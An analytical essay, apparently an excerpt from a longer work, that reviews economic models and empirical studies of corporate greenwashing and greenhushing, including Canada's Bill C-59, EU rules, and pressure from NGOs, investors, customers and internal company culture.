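Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, modelled which companies stop disclosing environmental information when somebody starts punishing greenwashers. Their company has two activities. Each one turns out well for the environment with probability *r*, adding *u* to the company's value, or badly, adding a smaller amount *d*. For each activity, the manager has probability *θ* of learning the outcome. The manager wants the highest possible share price. The manager can withhold facts but cannot lie, because outsiders can verify anything the company publishes. Investors know *r* and *θ*, but not what the manager has learned.

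In this model, a company greenwashes if its manager knows of one success and one failure and publishes only the success. An activist then investigates, and with probability *α* finds the failure and imposes a penalty *P*, for example through a boycott. The activist penalizes only selective disclosure, so a company with a bad record avoids the penalty if it admits the failure or says nothing.

A company can gain at most *u* − *d* by hiding only the failure. If the expected penalty *αP* is zero, it always does so. If *αP* is at least *u* − *d*, it never does, and instead publishes both results if *r* is below 1/(2 − *θ*) and neither otherwise.

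Suppose two companies each have two activities, and each activity has a 70% chance of turning out well. One company monitors itself closely, so its manager learns each result 90% of the time. Its threshold is 1/1.1, or 91%, and since 70% is below that, it publishes both results. The other company's manager learns each result only 20% of the time. Its threshold is 1/1.8, or 56%, and since 70% is above that, it publishes nothing. Investors expect good results from both companies, but they forgive silence only from the second, because its manager may well have nothing to report.

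When penalties are smaller, some companies still greenwash, especially those with middling prospects. A company that investors expect to fail gains a lot from announcing a success and loses little by admitting a failure, so it has no need to risk a penalty. A company that investors expect to do well gains little from announcing one success.

Raising the expected penalty therefore reduces greenwashing, but companies respond in different ways. Lyon and Maxwell's "informed browns", which have poor prospects and know their own records, disclose more. "Uninformed greens", which have good prospects but patchy information, stop disclosing. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that governments should encourage companies to install environmental management systems. Better internal data makes silence look suspicious, but in the model companies have no reason of their own to install these systems.

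As evidence, they cite annual reports from after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, in which major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental issues. That fits the prediction about informed browns only if the extra pages contained bad news, which a page count cannot show.

### Canada's law of June 2024

Canada used to be a clear example of lax regulation. From 2015, the Competition Bureau, which polices misleading advertising, intervened in only two cases about environmental claims, against the Volkswagen group over emissions tests and against Keurig over the recyclability of its coffee pods. Sood (2025), in *Bill C-59*, reports that the Bureau relied on outside experts in both cases and says its expertise is in advertising, not environmental science.

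On 20 June 2024 Bill C-59 became law and changed nearly every term in the decision rule. The penalties are up to C$10 million for a first violation and C$15 million for later ones, or three times what the company gained, or 3% of its worldwide revenue if nobody can work out the gain. The company now has to prove its claim, where previously the Bureau had to prove it false. Claims about a whole business had to rest on an "internationally recognized methodology", a phrase that confused many companies. From June 2025 private parties could also ask permission to take a case to the Competition Tribunal, which gave environmental groups a power similar to that of the activist in Lyon and Maxwell's model.

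Companies reacted before anyone had paid a penalty. The Pathways Alliance, a coalition of Canada's six largest oil sands producers, cleared its website of environmental and climate claims days before the bill became law, according to National Magazine's *From greenwashing to greenhushing*. By September 2024 at least 34 companies in the S&P/TSX Composite, Canada's main share index, had removed environmental disclosures from their websites or added disclaimers to them. These companies made up 15% of the index, and most were in energy.

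Sood collected that figure himself, and it combines removals with disclaimers, two very different reactions. He works at the Institute for Sustainable Finance, whose founding contributors are five large Canadian banks. One of them, the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), dropped its goal of C$500 billion in sustainable finance in April 2025 and blamed the law. Sood leaves open whether the bank's concern was justified. The funding is no particular reason to doubt the count, which anyone could check against archived web pages, but it is a reason to be cautious about the briefing's emphasis on unintended consequences.

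Sood analysed 204 responses to the public consultation, of which 173 warned that the law would discourage companies from disclosing information or investing in green projects. Mining, oil and gas companies sent the largest group of responses (38), and some letters from employees of the same industry were so alike that they may have come from a template. These responses show what the regulated industries feared, or wanted the government to think they feared.

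The Bureau published its final guidance on 5 June 2025. It said it would concentrate on advertising and leave investor reports alone unless companies reused them as marketing. It also confirmed a company that had taken proper care would only have to withdraw a misleading claim. Both points should have reassured honest companies, although the guidance is not binding and, in Sood's view, contains too few examples. Conor Chell, a partner at KPMG Law who advises energy companies, told National Magazine that some had started disclosing again, but in a "scrubbed or sanitized manner".

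On 26 March 2026 the Canadian government narrowed the law. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that companies no longer need an internationally recognized method for claims about their business, only "adequate and proper substantiation". Private parties can no longer challenge such claims before the Tribunal for lacking substantiation, but they can still challenge unproven claims about products and any false or misleading claim.

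Gowling expects the change to make companies speak more freely. KPMG thinks it may increase uncertainty, because it removed the only reference to established standards without replacing it. Both firms sell advice on these rules, and KPMG's first recommendation is a legal risk assessment. In terms of the decision rule, the government lowered the chance of being caught and made the standard vaguer but kept the penalties and the burden of proof, so the law is now both laxer and more uncertain. If companies went silent in 2024 because they feared private lawsuits, they should start restoring the claims they deleted.

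### Had the silent companies been greenwashing?

Whether these companies had been greenwashing depends partly on the definition. Most of the 34 were in energy, so many of them probably had been under the 2011 definition, which does not require a false claim, and the law turned them into silent brown firms. If greenwashing means misleading people, somebody has to check the deleted claims, because counting them does not show how many were false.

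"Greenhushing" properly means doing good environmental work and keeping quiet about it. In Corporate Knights' *Are corporate claims of ‘greenhushing’ just more greenwashing?*, Wren Montgomery, who wrote *The Means and End of Greenwash* with Lyon, argues that companies with nothing credible behind their claims "had merely stopped greenwashing".

Montgomery and colleagues interviewed more than 50 wine businesses that were greenhushing, and all but two held at least one recognized certification. They stayed silent mainly because they thought the market contained so much greenwashing that customers would take them for greenwashers too, rather than because they feared the law. If this holds more widely, weak rules silence good companies as well, and a strict law might eventually encourage them to speak up.

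Wine producers are very different from oil sands companies, and this view isn't disinterested either, since Montgomery's research helped inform the bill. But it does identify the right check, which is whether a silent company has certificates or measurements it could publish.

RBC's explanation is the hardest to accept, because a law about claims can give a bank reason to stop advertising a target but doesn't stop it from lending the money. Jennifer Quaid, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called the explanation a "cover" and suggested that sustainable finance was earning less than the bank had hoped. She also thought companies were trying not to annoy President Trump. Julien Beaulieu, a lawyer who studies corporate climate responsibility, acknowledged that RBC might be doing the same work without marketing it.

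American politics explains less of the earlier retreat, because Pathways cleared its website in June 2024 and Sood's count dates from that September, both before the US election. The timing leaves little doubt that the law caused much of the silence.

Lyon and Maxwell's model only partly fits the Canadian reaction. It predicts that companies with poor prospects and good information will respond to a higher penalty by disclosing more, but energy companies, which ought to know their emissions, mostly deleted or hedged their claims. One possible reason is that the model covers only facts that outsiders can verify, while Canadian companies had also been making promises about distant years, which no further disclosure could verify. Another may be that the model's activist punishes only hidden failures, while the Canadian law also penalizes true claims that a company cannot prove.

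### Banned words, mandatory reports and outside checks

The European Union has instead dealt with the vagueness by banning vague words. Under its directive on Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition, which took effect on 27 September 2026, companies can no longer sell products with generic claims such as "green", "eco-friendly" or "climate neutral". Clancy (2026), in *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*, calls the directive "more prescriptive than its predecessor".

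Banning specific words leaves much less room for doubt than banning deception in general, so it should reduce the kind of uncertainty Kmart faced. But Gros (2026) points out in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies still have no clear way to prove the claims they are allowed to make. A company that wants to make a specific, true claim is in much the same position as a Canadian company.

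Regulation has still changed a great deal since 2011, when Delmas and Burbano described a patchwork of national guidelines, including a British one that resembled the FTC's. KPMG now warns Canadian companies that advertise in the UK, the EU or Australia that it considers the regimes there more rigorous and punitive than anything Canada's Competition Bureau has done.

Proof requires data, and Delmas and Burbano recommend compulsory, verified reports that would supply it. They cite studies showing that Australian companies' environmental reporting improved significantly after it became compulsory in 1998. Better reporting makes greenwashing easier to detect but doesn't necessarily reduce it.

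Under a 1992 law, American electric utilities could voluntarily report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions to the government, either for the whole company or for individual projects. Lyon and Maxwell describe a study by Kim and Lyon, who compared those reports with actual emissions from 1995 to 2003. Participating utilities reported cuts while their emissions rose, and emissions fell at the utilities that stayed out. This was legal. Because utilities chose whether to join, the study cannot show that the programme caused the exaggeration, as those with rising emissions may have had the most reason to sign up. It does show that a government register offers little protection against misleading claims when companies don't have to report complete figures.

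The wider record on compulsory reporting is mixed. *A Framework for Mitigating Greenwashing in Sustainability Reporting* (2026), in which researchers at Vytautas Magnus University in Lithuania review 49 papers, concludes that compulsory reporting has so far done little to improve the quality of disclosure. It also cites a finding that stronger environmental policies go with more greenwashing. This does not necessarily contradict the 2011 framework, because strict pollution rules are not the same as strict advertising rules. Strict pollution rules may increase the reward for looking clean, or bring more cases to light.

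The review is more positive about assurance, in which an outside auditor or consultant checks the company's report. Two Chinese studies found less greenwashing among companies that obtained it. In one, these companies later spent more on the environment, produced more green innovations and used fewer empty slogans, and the effect was stronger when an audit firm did the checking. The other found a larger effect in companies not owned by the state and in those whose managers held few shares.

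Other papers in the review are much less encouraging about assurance. Most assurance is "limited", which means the checker does less work and gives a weaker opinion. Auditors often lack environmental training and depend on the company's managers for evidence. Some companies suspected of greenwashing have used an assurance statement to make an exaggerated report look credible.

Selection is another problem with the Chinese results. Assurance is still voluntary in most of the world, and companies with accurate reports have less to fear from an auditor, so they may be more willing to pay for one. A law requiring assurance above a certain company size would help to settle this, because researchers could compare companies just above the threshold with those just below it.

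## Pressure from campaigners, customers, investors and competitors

Besides the law, the 2011 framework lists four outside pressures on a company: campaigners and the media, customers, investors, and competitors. In the decision rule for greenwashing, scrutiny by campaigners and journalists makes a company more likely to be caught, and demand from customers and investors increases the company's gain.

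The reward for a green claim and the risk of exposure tend to grow together. Delmas and Burbano observe that when the public cares more about the environment, activists gain influence and the media have more reason to report greenwashing. Consumers also buy more green products. Suppose a brown firm would gain $1 million from a green claim and faces a 10% chance of an exposure that would cost it $5 million. The expected cost is $500,000, so the claim is profitable. If public concern grows and the gain doubles to $2 million, the claim is still profitable at a 30% chance of exposure, where the expected cost is $1.5 million, but not at 50%, where it is $2.5 million.

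Outside pressure therefore has no single predicted effect on greenwashing. A study that doesn't separate scrutiny from demand could find that pressure increases greenwashing, decreases it or has no effect.

Making an environmental claim can also attract scrutiny. A Canadian group campaigning against pollution from salmon farms targeted the supermarket chain Safeway because it presented itself as a good environmentalist. The group parodied Safeway's slogan "Ingredients for Life" in a large *New York Times* advertisement that showed dead seals under the heading "Ingredients for Extinction".

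### Scrutiny and selective disclosure

In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou tested the effect of scrutiny on selective disclosure among 4,750 listed companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. Their selective disclosure score is positive when a company leaves out its more damaging figures.

In a draft of the paper, Marquis and Toffel give an average score of −0.10, which means that companies typically reported their more damaging indicators more fully than their harmless ones. They estimated these effects:

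| Expected to reduce selective disclosure | Estimated effect | Did the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Greater environmental damage | −0.101 | Yes |
| More environmental NGOs per head in the home country | +0.003 | No |
| Stronger civil liberties and political rights there | +0.001 | No |
| Closer links between that country and the rest of the world | −0.105 | Yes |
| A listing on a foreign stock exchange | −0.027 | Yes |
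| All sales abroad rather than none | −0.019 | Weakly |

The first four effects are for a one-standard-deviation change. The effect of environmental damage is fairly large, at 44% of a standard deviation in the disclosure score. The effect of foreign listing is harder to judge, because the draft's predicted scores for companies with and without a foreign listing differ by twice its estimate of the effect.

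NGOs and civil liberties had no effect on the average company, but they did affect polluters. According to the draft's estimates, one standard deviation more NGOs in a company's home country lowers its score by about 0.014 if the company does one standard deviation more damage than average. It raises the score by about 0.018 if the company does one standard deviation less damage than average, so the two effects roughly cancel. The interaction between NGOs and damage is statistically significant, but 0.014 is only 6% of a standard deviation.

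This supports the framework's claim that monitoring deters brown firms, although the deterrent looks weak. The lack of an average effect is poor evidence against the claim because Delmas and Burbano make no prediction about clean companies.

The main result fits Delmas and Burbano's framework less well. They treat poor performers as the likely greenwashers, but the companies that did the most environmental damage were the least selective in what they disclosed. In *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou explain that polluters have more reputation to gain from greenwashing but also attract more scrutiny, and that scrutiny "trumps the enticement to bolster reputations".

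Another possible explanation is that many of the worst polluters score low simply because companies commonly publish their carbon figures. A steel or cement producer that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions gets a low score, because those gases make up most of its damage. Marquis and Toffel control for industry, size and whether the home country had ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which should remove part of the problem. Their damage figures are also estimates, which the data provider Trucost derives from each company's revenue in each industry and the pollution typical of that industry.

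### What happens to companies that campaigners accuse

Marquis and Toffel infer scrutiny from a company's pollution and its home country. Brendel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of NGO Activism*, instead collected 1,212 accusations of misleading environmental or social claims, which 329 NGOs made against 287 listed companies between 2011 and 2022. The NGOs mostly chose large and well-known companies, especially consumer brands, oil and gas producers and heavy carbon emitters, so polluters do seem to attract more scrutiny.

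In the three days around an accusation, the company's share price fell by an average of 0.34% relative to the market, and by a further half a percentage point if the accusation concerned an environmental issue likely to affect the company's finances. For a company worth $10 billion, a 0.34% fall is a loss of $34 million, which is 3,400 times the $10,000 fine that Delmas and Burbano describe.

Investors are less attentive when nobody makes an accusation. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026) cites a study by Jiang and colleagues, who found that the market reacted only weakly when companies missed their own carbon targets.

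Companies responded publicly to only 10% of the accusations. After accusations about climate claims, companies cut their Scope 1 emissions, those from their own operations, by 12% compared with companies that NGOs had not accused. But their Scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers and customers, rose enough to cancel the reduction. Brendel and colleagues suspect that companies moved the pollution into their supply chains.

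An earlier version of the research, *Scrutinizing Corporate Sustainability Claims*, found that companies accused of environmental greenwashing later disclosed less environmental information. The 2011 framework describes this change, from greenwashing firm to silent brown firm. The finding also fits Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which the threat of being penalized by activists makes some companies stop disclosing.

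However, NGOs choose their targets, and Brendel and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside event that would let them separate the effect of an accusation from the effect of whatever led to it. For example, an NGO might accuse a company when investors are already pressing it to cut emissions.

### Customers

The framework predicts more greenwashing where customers want greener companies. Some of the best evidence concerns companies that sell to other companies. Deng (2025) studied the supply chain programme of the Carbon Disclosure Project (CDP), in which large customers ask their suppliers for greenhouse gas data. After a supplier's customers joined, its Scope 1 emissions fell relative to those of similar suppliers outside the programme. The fall was larger when the customers had more bargaining power and more reason to monitor emissions.

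This doesn't contradict the framework, because Deng measured emissions, not claims. These customers also asked for specific data and had reason to follow up on it, so the programme combined demand with scrutiny. A fall in Scope 1 emissions alone doesn't prove that total pollution fell, since companies in Brendel and colleagues' study shifted emissions to their suppliers.

*The Paradox of Environmental Disclosure* reported a less encouraging result for Chinese listed companies from 2010 to 2023. When customers disclosed more environmental information, their suppliers did too, but the pressure may also have led some suppliers to falsify their reports. The paper links this to the lack of compulsory disclosure in China. Both studies can be right, because a supplier can cut its emissions and also exaggerate the cut. The most important factor is probably whether customers can check their suppliers'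 claims.

Shoppers are much less able to check green claims, and the reward they offer may be smaller than Delmas and Burbano assume. Stanford University (2025) reports a study in which consumer purchases alone gave large, well-known brands little incentive to add sustainable features widely. Shoppers could still give companies a reason to greenwash, because a green label costs much less than a greener product and a small rise in sales could cover it. More than half of the greenwashing accusations that Brendel and colleagues collected concerned messages to consumers, such as advertisements and packaging.

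### Investors

*Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) is close to an ideal test of the framework. It covers 228,912 transcripts of conference calls held between 2002 and 2019 by US companies that report toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency. In most of these calls, managers discuss results with investors. The researchers counted language typical of deception, such as vague or evasive wording, within a 20-word window around each environmental term.

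Companies with more toxic releases per dollar of sales used more deceptive language. The link was stronger where institutional investors, such as pension and mutual funds, owned more of the shares. Among companies that polluted about as much, the more deceptive ones had higher share returns, received more money from green funds and got better environmental ratings. Some of these rewards faded as more accurate information came out. Managers used more deceptive language in the year of the pollution and the first half of the next year, when outsiders knew least about it.

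These findings support the prediction that investor demand encourages greenwashing, but they don't prove it, because institutional investors don't pick companies at random. They may favor large companies whose lawyers prefer vague wording regardless of who invests. To get closer to a causal effect, the study used additions to the list of chemicals that companies must report. Companies that had to report newly listed chemicals used more deceptive language, which is evidence that having pollution to explain makes managers evasive regardless of who owns the shares.

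Marquis and colleagues found that dirtier companies disclosed less selectively, while here dirtier companies spoke more deceptively. The studies differ in period, countries and measure of pollution, but the most important difference is probably that one measured disclosure and the other measured speech. Campaigners can spot a missing carbon figure more easily than a vague answer on a conference call. Scrutiny might therefore lead companies to publish their worst numbers but speak evasively about them. No study has tested this by following the same companies' reports and calls.

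Companies can also make themselves look cleaner without reducing total pollution. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, found that US companies under environmental pressure sold polluting plants to buyers under less pressure, often their own suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners. Total pollution did not fall. The sellers promoted their sustainability policies in later conference calls, earned higher returns and received better ESG ratings.

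The framework's definition handles these sales badly. If the seller's environmental performance now counts as good, the seller becomes a vocal green firm, even though the assets it sold are still polluting. A definition based on whether people are left with a false impression would count this as greenwashing.

### Competitors

Arouri, El Ghoul and Gomes, in *Greenwashing and product market competition*, studied 324 US companies from 2005 to 2015 and found that competition reduced greenwashing, though the effect depended on the level of environmental costs. By contrast, research described in UNSW BusinessThink's *How to spot and avoid greenwashing in supply chains* found that companies facing intense competition were more likely to fake a green image, and that heavy advertisers were more aggressive about publicizing their green suppliers.

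Either result is plausible. In a crowded market, a company has more reason to stand out, but customers who feel cheated can also leave more easily. The strongest research design uses large, unexpected cuts in US import tariffs, which exposed companies to foreign competition. According to ECGI's *When market frictions reduce, carbon performance improves*, those companies became more carbon-efficient, but the research doesn't cover their environmental claims.

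None of these studies tests competitive pressure as Delmas and Burbano define it. Their prediction is that a brown firm is more likely to greenwash as more of its rivals make green claims, which is different from having more rivals. A company whose only rival constantly makes green claims faces strong pressure in their sense, even though it has little competition in the economic sense. A direct test would be to count how many rivals had already made green claims and see whether the next company followed.

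### Why greenwashing can settle at a stable level

Ille and Sanchez Carrera (2025), in *Why do firms choose to greenwash*, built a model in which rewards and deterrents act together. Each firm can invest in green technology, stay brown or greenwash, and the payoffs are fractions of its ordinary profit:

- A brown firm earns its ordinary profit.
- A green firm gains a premium *σ* from customers and investors and pays a cost *c* for being green.
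- A greenwashing firm gains the same premium and pays a smaller cost *μ* for pretending. If the public catches it, it loses the premium and pays a penalty *ρ* instead.

Public suspicion equals the proportion of fakes among firms that look green. The chance of detection is that proportion minus *ν*, the greenwashers' skill at imitation. If 90% of the green-looking firms are fakes and *ν* is 0.5, each fake has a 40% chance of detection. Firms gradually switch to whichever strategy earns more.

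When greenwashers are rare, nobody suspects them and pretending is safe, so more firms do it. Suspicion then rises until pretending earns no more than being green. If the premium is high enough for green firms to survive at all, the share of greenwashers settles at

*ν* + (*c* − *μ*) / (*σ* − *μ* + *ρ*)

Another greenwasher would push detection up and earn less than a green firm, while one fewer would make pretending more profitable again.

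With the costs from the paper's simulations (*c* = 60%, *μ* = 40%, *ρ* = 10%) and an imitation skill of 0.5, the equations give these results:

| Green premium | Where the industry settles |
|---|---|
| 45% | All brown |
| 55% | All greenwashing |
| 65% | All greenwashing |
| 75% | 94% greenwashing, 6% green |
| 95% | 81% greenwashing, 19% green |

Raising the premium from 45% to 55% turns an industry of silent brown firms into one of greenwashers, because greenwashing becomes profitable while genuine investment remains unprofitable. Delmas and Burbano describe this effect of demand. From 75% upwards, a higher premium reduces greenwashing, because greenwashers have more to lose if caught.

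The effect of scrutiny also depends on the premium. At a 55% premium, tripling the penalty to 30% turns all the greenwashers back into brown firms, but at a 75% premium it cuts greenwashing only from 94% to 81%. Reducing imitation skill from 0.5 to 0.3 does more, cutting greenwashing to 74%, which is an argument for transparency over heavier punishment.

The percentages mean little, because the model is not based on data and every firm in this version faces the same costs. The equal costs are why whole industries switch at once. Ille and Sanchez Carrera also simulated 2,690 firms that copied only their neighbours. With a 75% premium, about a third of the firms ended up green instead of 6%, because clusters of green firms survived the early spread of greenwashing.

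### Copying a rival's claims

A company that has kept quiet about its poor environmental record may start advertising its concern for the climate once its rivals all do. Delmas and Burbano call this a market driver, and explain it by companies' fear of falling behind rivals and their tendency to imitate organizations that seem legitimate. The first reason is a response to the market, but the second is closer to following a norm.

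The Swiss bank UBS adopted a more progressive climate policy after an internal report showed that it lagged behind its competitors in making public commitments. Its managers may have worried about losing clients, or they may have disliked being different from their competitors.

In principle the two motives lead to different behaviour. A company responding to the market would copy claims where customers or investors compare it with its rivals, and drop them when they no longer help it win business or investment. If it were following a norm instead, it would copy respected companies that it doesn't compete with, and keep repeating the claims when nobody rewarded it.

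When every company makes a claim, it no longer wins customers for any of them, but a company that stays silent may still lose customers if they start to wonder what it is hiding. The gain in the decision rule is then the loss that the company avoids by making the claim too. Copying is still a market response in this case, so the fact that everyone makes a claim doesn't show that it is a norm.

Companies can also make the same claim without copying each other, if the same large customer has asked all of them for a climate policy. Or a company may see that nobody punished its rival's claim and conclude that the regulator isn't watching, so it is less likely to be caught than it had thought.

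Ille and Sanchez Carrera's simulations include both profit and peer influence. A green firm is more likely to start greenwashing if a greenwashing neighbour earns more than it does, and more likely still if greenwashing has been common and profitable nearby. This peer influence operates only when the most profitable neighbour is a greenwasher, so in this model a norm can strengthen the profit incentive but can't replace it. Brown firms respond only to profit, so the model omits peer influence on the firms that Delmas and Burbano write about.

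A researcher could separate the motives by finding a company that drops its green claims for reasons unrelated to its rivals' customers, such as a multinational that deletes its claims worldwide because of a Canadian law. If only its direct competitors in other countries then dropped their claims, the market would be the better explanation. If similar companies that never compete with it also dropped theirs, that would point to a norm.

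For now, the market explanation has slightly more support. In the survey of contractors, pressure to resemble other organizations had no detectable effect on greenwashing. The clearest evidence for norms comes from Marquis and Toffel, who found less selective disclosure in countries with more links to the rest of the world and interpret those links as exposure to a norm of full reporting. This result is a little fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when they handled missing data with a different method.

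How to stop companies from copying each other's claims depends on why they do it. If they fear losing business, a rule that binds all of them would help, because the first company to drop its claims would otherwise be at a disadvantage. If they are following a norm, one respected company admitting its real record might be enough to change what the others do.

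## Incentives, ethical climate, inertia and internal communication

Companies that face the same regulators, customers and rivals often behave differently. Delmas and Burbano attribute part of this difference to what happens inside the company. Their diagram puts incentives and ethical climate in one box, but this section covers them separately because they work differently.

### Four routes to a false claim

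A company's incentive structure is what it formally rewards and punishes. Delmas and Burbano warn about quotas for green publicity, citing two cases outside environmental marketing in which observers blamed targets for misconduct. General Electric defrauded the US government on a missile-warhead contract in 1985. Eastern Airlines, which rewarded punctual flights and punished late ones, faced indictments in 1990 over falsified maintenance records. The Eastern case shows that a target for one thing can lead employees to lie about another.

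Ethical climate is the staff's shared, unwritten view of what conduct the company expects, and it comes in three kinds. If a marketing manager can't confirm that a bottle is recyclable, her colleagues in an egoistic climate expect her to ask what calling it recyclable would do for her or the company. In a benevolent climate, they expect her to ask whom the claim would help or harm, and in a principled climate, whether the law or the company's code allows it.

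The prediction that egoistic climates produce the most greenwashing is plausible on average, but an egoistic company will avoid greenwashing if exposure would do it too much harm, and benevolent staff may exaggerate for a cause they believe in. A principled climate reduces greenwashing only if its principles cover advertising.

Delmas and Burbano expect organizational inertia in large, old companies and during mergers and changes of chief executive. Long supply contracts and old habits can delay an announced change even when a leader works hard to keep the promise, which distinguishes inertia from a manager's own procrastination.

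Poor internal communication can make a company's claim about its current product false from the start, for example when a supplier has changed a component and nobody has told the packaging department. This differs from inertia, which makes a company late in keeping a promise.

| Driver | Who knows that the claim is false? | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad incentives | The person making it, unless they avoid finding out | Change the target |
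| Egoistic climate | Often several people, none of whom objects | Change what leaders do and tolerate |
| Inertia | Nobody at first | Promise less, or later |
| Poor communication | Somebody in another department | Make technical staff check claims |

These causes overlap more than the table shows. A manager with a quota may decide not to check a claim with the engineers, because the answer could cost her the bonus. The quota is the cause, though from outside it looks like poor communication. A chief executive who sincerely announces a clean-up, then repeats the announcement three years later, aware that nothing has happened, has moved from inertia to knowing exaggeration.

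### Size, industry and profitability

Firm characteristics change the costs and benefits of a green claim, but being large or profitable doesn't itself make anybody lie or blunder.

Greenwashing is much more common in some industries than in others. Keresztúri, Berlinger and Lublóy, in *Environmental policy and stakeholder engagement*, studied 1,218 large and medium-sized companies in 23 developed economies from 2008 to 2020. They counted a company as greenwashing if its environmental rating improved while a court or regulator held it responsible for severe environmental damage. About 7% of all the companies met that test at least once, compared with over 40% of those in the energy sector. These are minimum figures, since the test misses companies that pollute without an official finding against them.

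Companies with more independent board members were less likely to greenwash. Board independence is not one of the twelve drivers, but it seems a natural addition because outside directors can question a claim without risking a promotion.

The effect of company size is hard to interpret because larger companies have more customers, face more campaigners and probably have more inertia. A finding that large companies greenwash more would therefore be consistent with several drivers.

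### Executives' pay and job security

Executives may also gain personally from greenwashing. *Greenwashing: Measurement and Implications*, a working paper from July 2024, covers 4,060 US companies between 2007 and 2021. The researchers trained a language model to find sentences in investor conference calls in which executives praised their own company's environmental record or plans. For each year, they ranked companies by the amount of such talk and by their environmental incidents in the RepRisk database, scaled both ranks from 0 to 1 and added them to get a greenwashing score. Companies with no such talk scored 0.

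This score can overstate greenwashing by vocal green firms. A company that talks about the environment more than any other but has hardly any incidents scores about 1, the same as a company in the middle on both measures. Across the sample, the score correlates more strongly with talk (0.60) than with incidents (0.40).

After the Paris climate agreement of 2015, chief executives of high-scoring companies were less likely to be forced out the following year, and poor profits were less likely to get them fired. Their pay depended less on the share price and more often on environmental performance. High-scoring companies also received better environmental ratings from three agencies. Their shareholders did worse, however. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a return 0.09 percentage points lower in the five days after a call and a return on assets 0.9 points lower the next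 year. The researchers conclude that managers greenwash to benefit themselves at shareholders' expense.

I think this goes further than the evidence. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish causes. Their regressions relate green talk to environmental pay clauses a year later, whereas the 2011 driver requires pay to lead to talk. A company's score also changes slowly (its correlation with the score four years earlier is 0.57), which makes the order hard to establish. Many of the results lose statistical significance when the researchers compare each company only with itself over time. A company with a big wind-power business might talk about it on calls and also pay its chief executive for expanding it, without deceiving anyone.

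It is also uncertain whether shareholders lose money from greenwashing. In the study of deceptive language on conference calls, the more evasive of two similar polluters tended to have higher share returns. If greenwashing also benefits shareholders, a company may do it even without a self-serving manager.

Research on pay tied to environmental goals is mixed. The working paper cites Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) and Cohen and colleagues (2023), whose results indicate that such pay can improve environmental and social performance. It also cites Vargas and Kuhn (2023), who examined bonuses at DWS, Deutsche Bank's fund-management subsidiary, and concluded that its sustainability targets gave top managers "massive incentives" to greenwash.

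An environmental bonus can encourage or discourage greenwashing, depending largely on what it measures. Suppose a chief executive earns a $500,000 bonus if the company's environmental rating rises. New filters would raise the rating at a cost of $20 million, and a glossier sustainability report would raise it just as much for $200,000. The bonus is the same either way, so the report is the obvious choice. If the bonus depended on measured emissions, the report would earn the executive nothing.

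### Obedience and rewards for ethics

Blome, Foerstl and Schleper (2017), in *Antecedents of green supplier championing and greenwashing*, tested leadership and ethics rewards together. They surveyed one purchasing manager at each of 118 companies in Germany, all of which had a code of conduct on sustainability. They measured greenwashing by asking how far the manager agreed, on a seven-point scale, that the code was only "window dressing" and served only the company's public image. The average answer was about 2, so most managers disagreed.

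The study also included questions on whether the boss was always right and people had to do as they were told. Companies one standard deviation higher on this measure of obedience scored about 0.41 standard deviations higher on greenwashing. Ethical leadership, meaning that senior managers set a good example, was associated with slightly less greenwashing, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

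The most surprising result concerns ethical incentives, which means rewarding ethical behaviour and punishing the opposite. They made the link between obedience and greenwashing stronger. The estimates imply roughly these effects of one extra standard deviation of obedience:

| Ethical incentives | Increase in greenwashing |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.41 |
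| One standard deviation above average | 0.63 |

Blome and colleagues suggest that staff who have learned to obey will meet formal requirements without acting on their substance. If so, one of the 2011 recommendations, to reward employees who identify false claims and punish those who contribute to them, might mostly produce more ethics paperwork in a company where nobody contradicts the boss.

Another explanation is that the same person answered all the questions, and a cynic who thinks the boss is always right probably also thinks the code is for show. A standard check for this bias found no sign of it, but the check is not very sensitive. Causation could also run the other way, if companies that adopt a code for appearances add ethics rewards for the same reason.

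A company can demand obedience for selfish, benevolent or legalistic reasons, so obedience is not the same as an egoistic climate either. The survey therefore supports the general idea that culture matters, but it doesn't test the prediction about egoistic climates. It also complicates the advice to adopt an ethics code, because all 118 companies had one and the greenwashing consisted of adopting it insincerely.

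### Faking it or muddling through

The best evidence on intent comes from interviews. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinationals in seven industries, drawing on interviews with 169 executives and 190 outsiders, such as campaigners, regulators and unions. All 17 companies had adopted policies on social responsibility, including environmental matters. Seven carried them out consistently, five did so partly and five did little. The study grouped the companies in pairs and threes by industry and size, with at least one in each group that carried out its policies and one that did not.

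They scored each company on four conditions:

- how easily companies in its industry can hide what they do
- whether outsiders agree about what the industry owes society
- whether the company's managers agree with each other about that
- whether managers see social responsibility as a business opportunity or as a way to reduce risk and cost

The study scored the ease of hiding by comparing outsiders' ratings of companies with a rating agency's. Outsiders were consistently too generous in banking and food.

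Then they used the same kind of fuzzy-set analysis as the study of contractors, and found two combinations of conditions that led to decoupling, the gap between policy and practice. One, which they call "evasive", occurs where hiding is easy, managers see responsibility as a matter of risk and cost, and managers disagree among themselves. Three companies fit it, under the pseudonyms Consumption, Energetic and Miner. In all three, the social responsibility unit belonged to the communications or corporate relations department. An executive at Energetic summed up the attitude there as "I do things well and I tell them even better."

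The other combination, which they call "emergent", occurs when outsiders want conflicting things and managers disagree about what to do. It also fits three companies, Silicon, Technic and Scientific. Headquarters had not set out to deceive, but it left implementation to regions and business units, which each handled it differently. A campaigner who had visited Technic's factories in China said that headquarters staff did not have enough information about conditions there. The executive in charge at Scientific wanted one worldwide standard but could not get it.

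Companies that fit either combination nearly always failed to carry out their policies (a consistency of 0.87, where 1 is perfect). The two combinations account for a little over half of the decoupling in the sample (a coverage of 0.58). A mining or oil company called Resource fits neither. Its managers shared a narrow view of their duties, and campaigners targeted it heavily. Crilly and colleagues tentatively suggest that the attacks united the managers against their critics.

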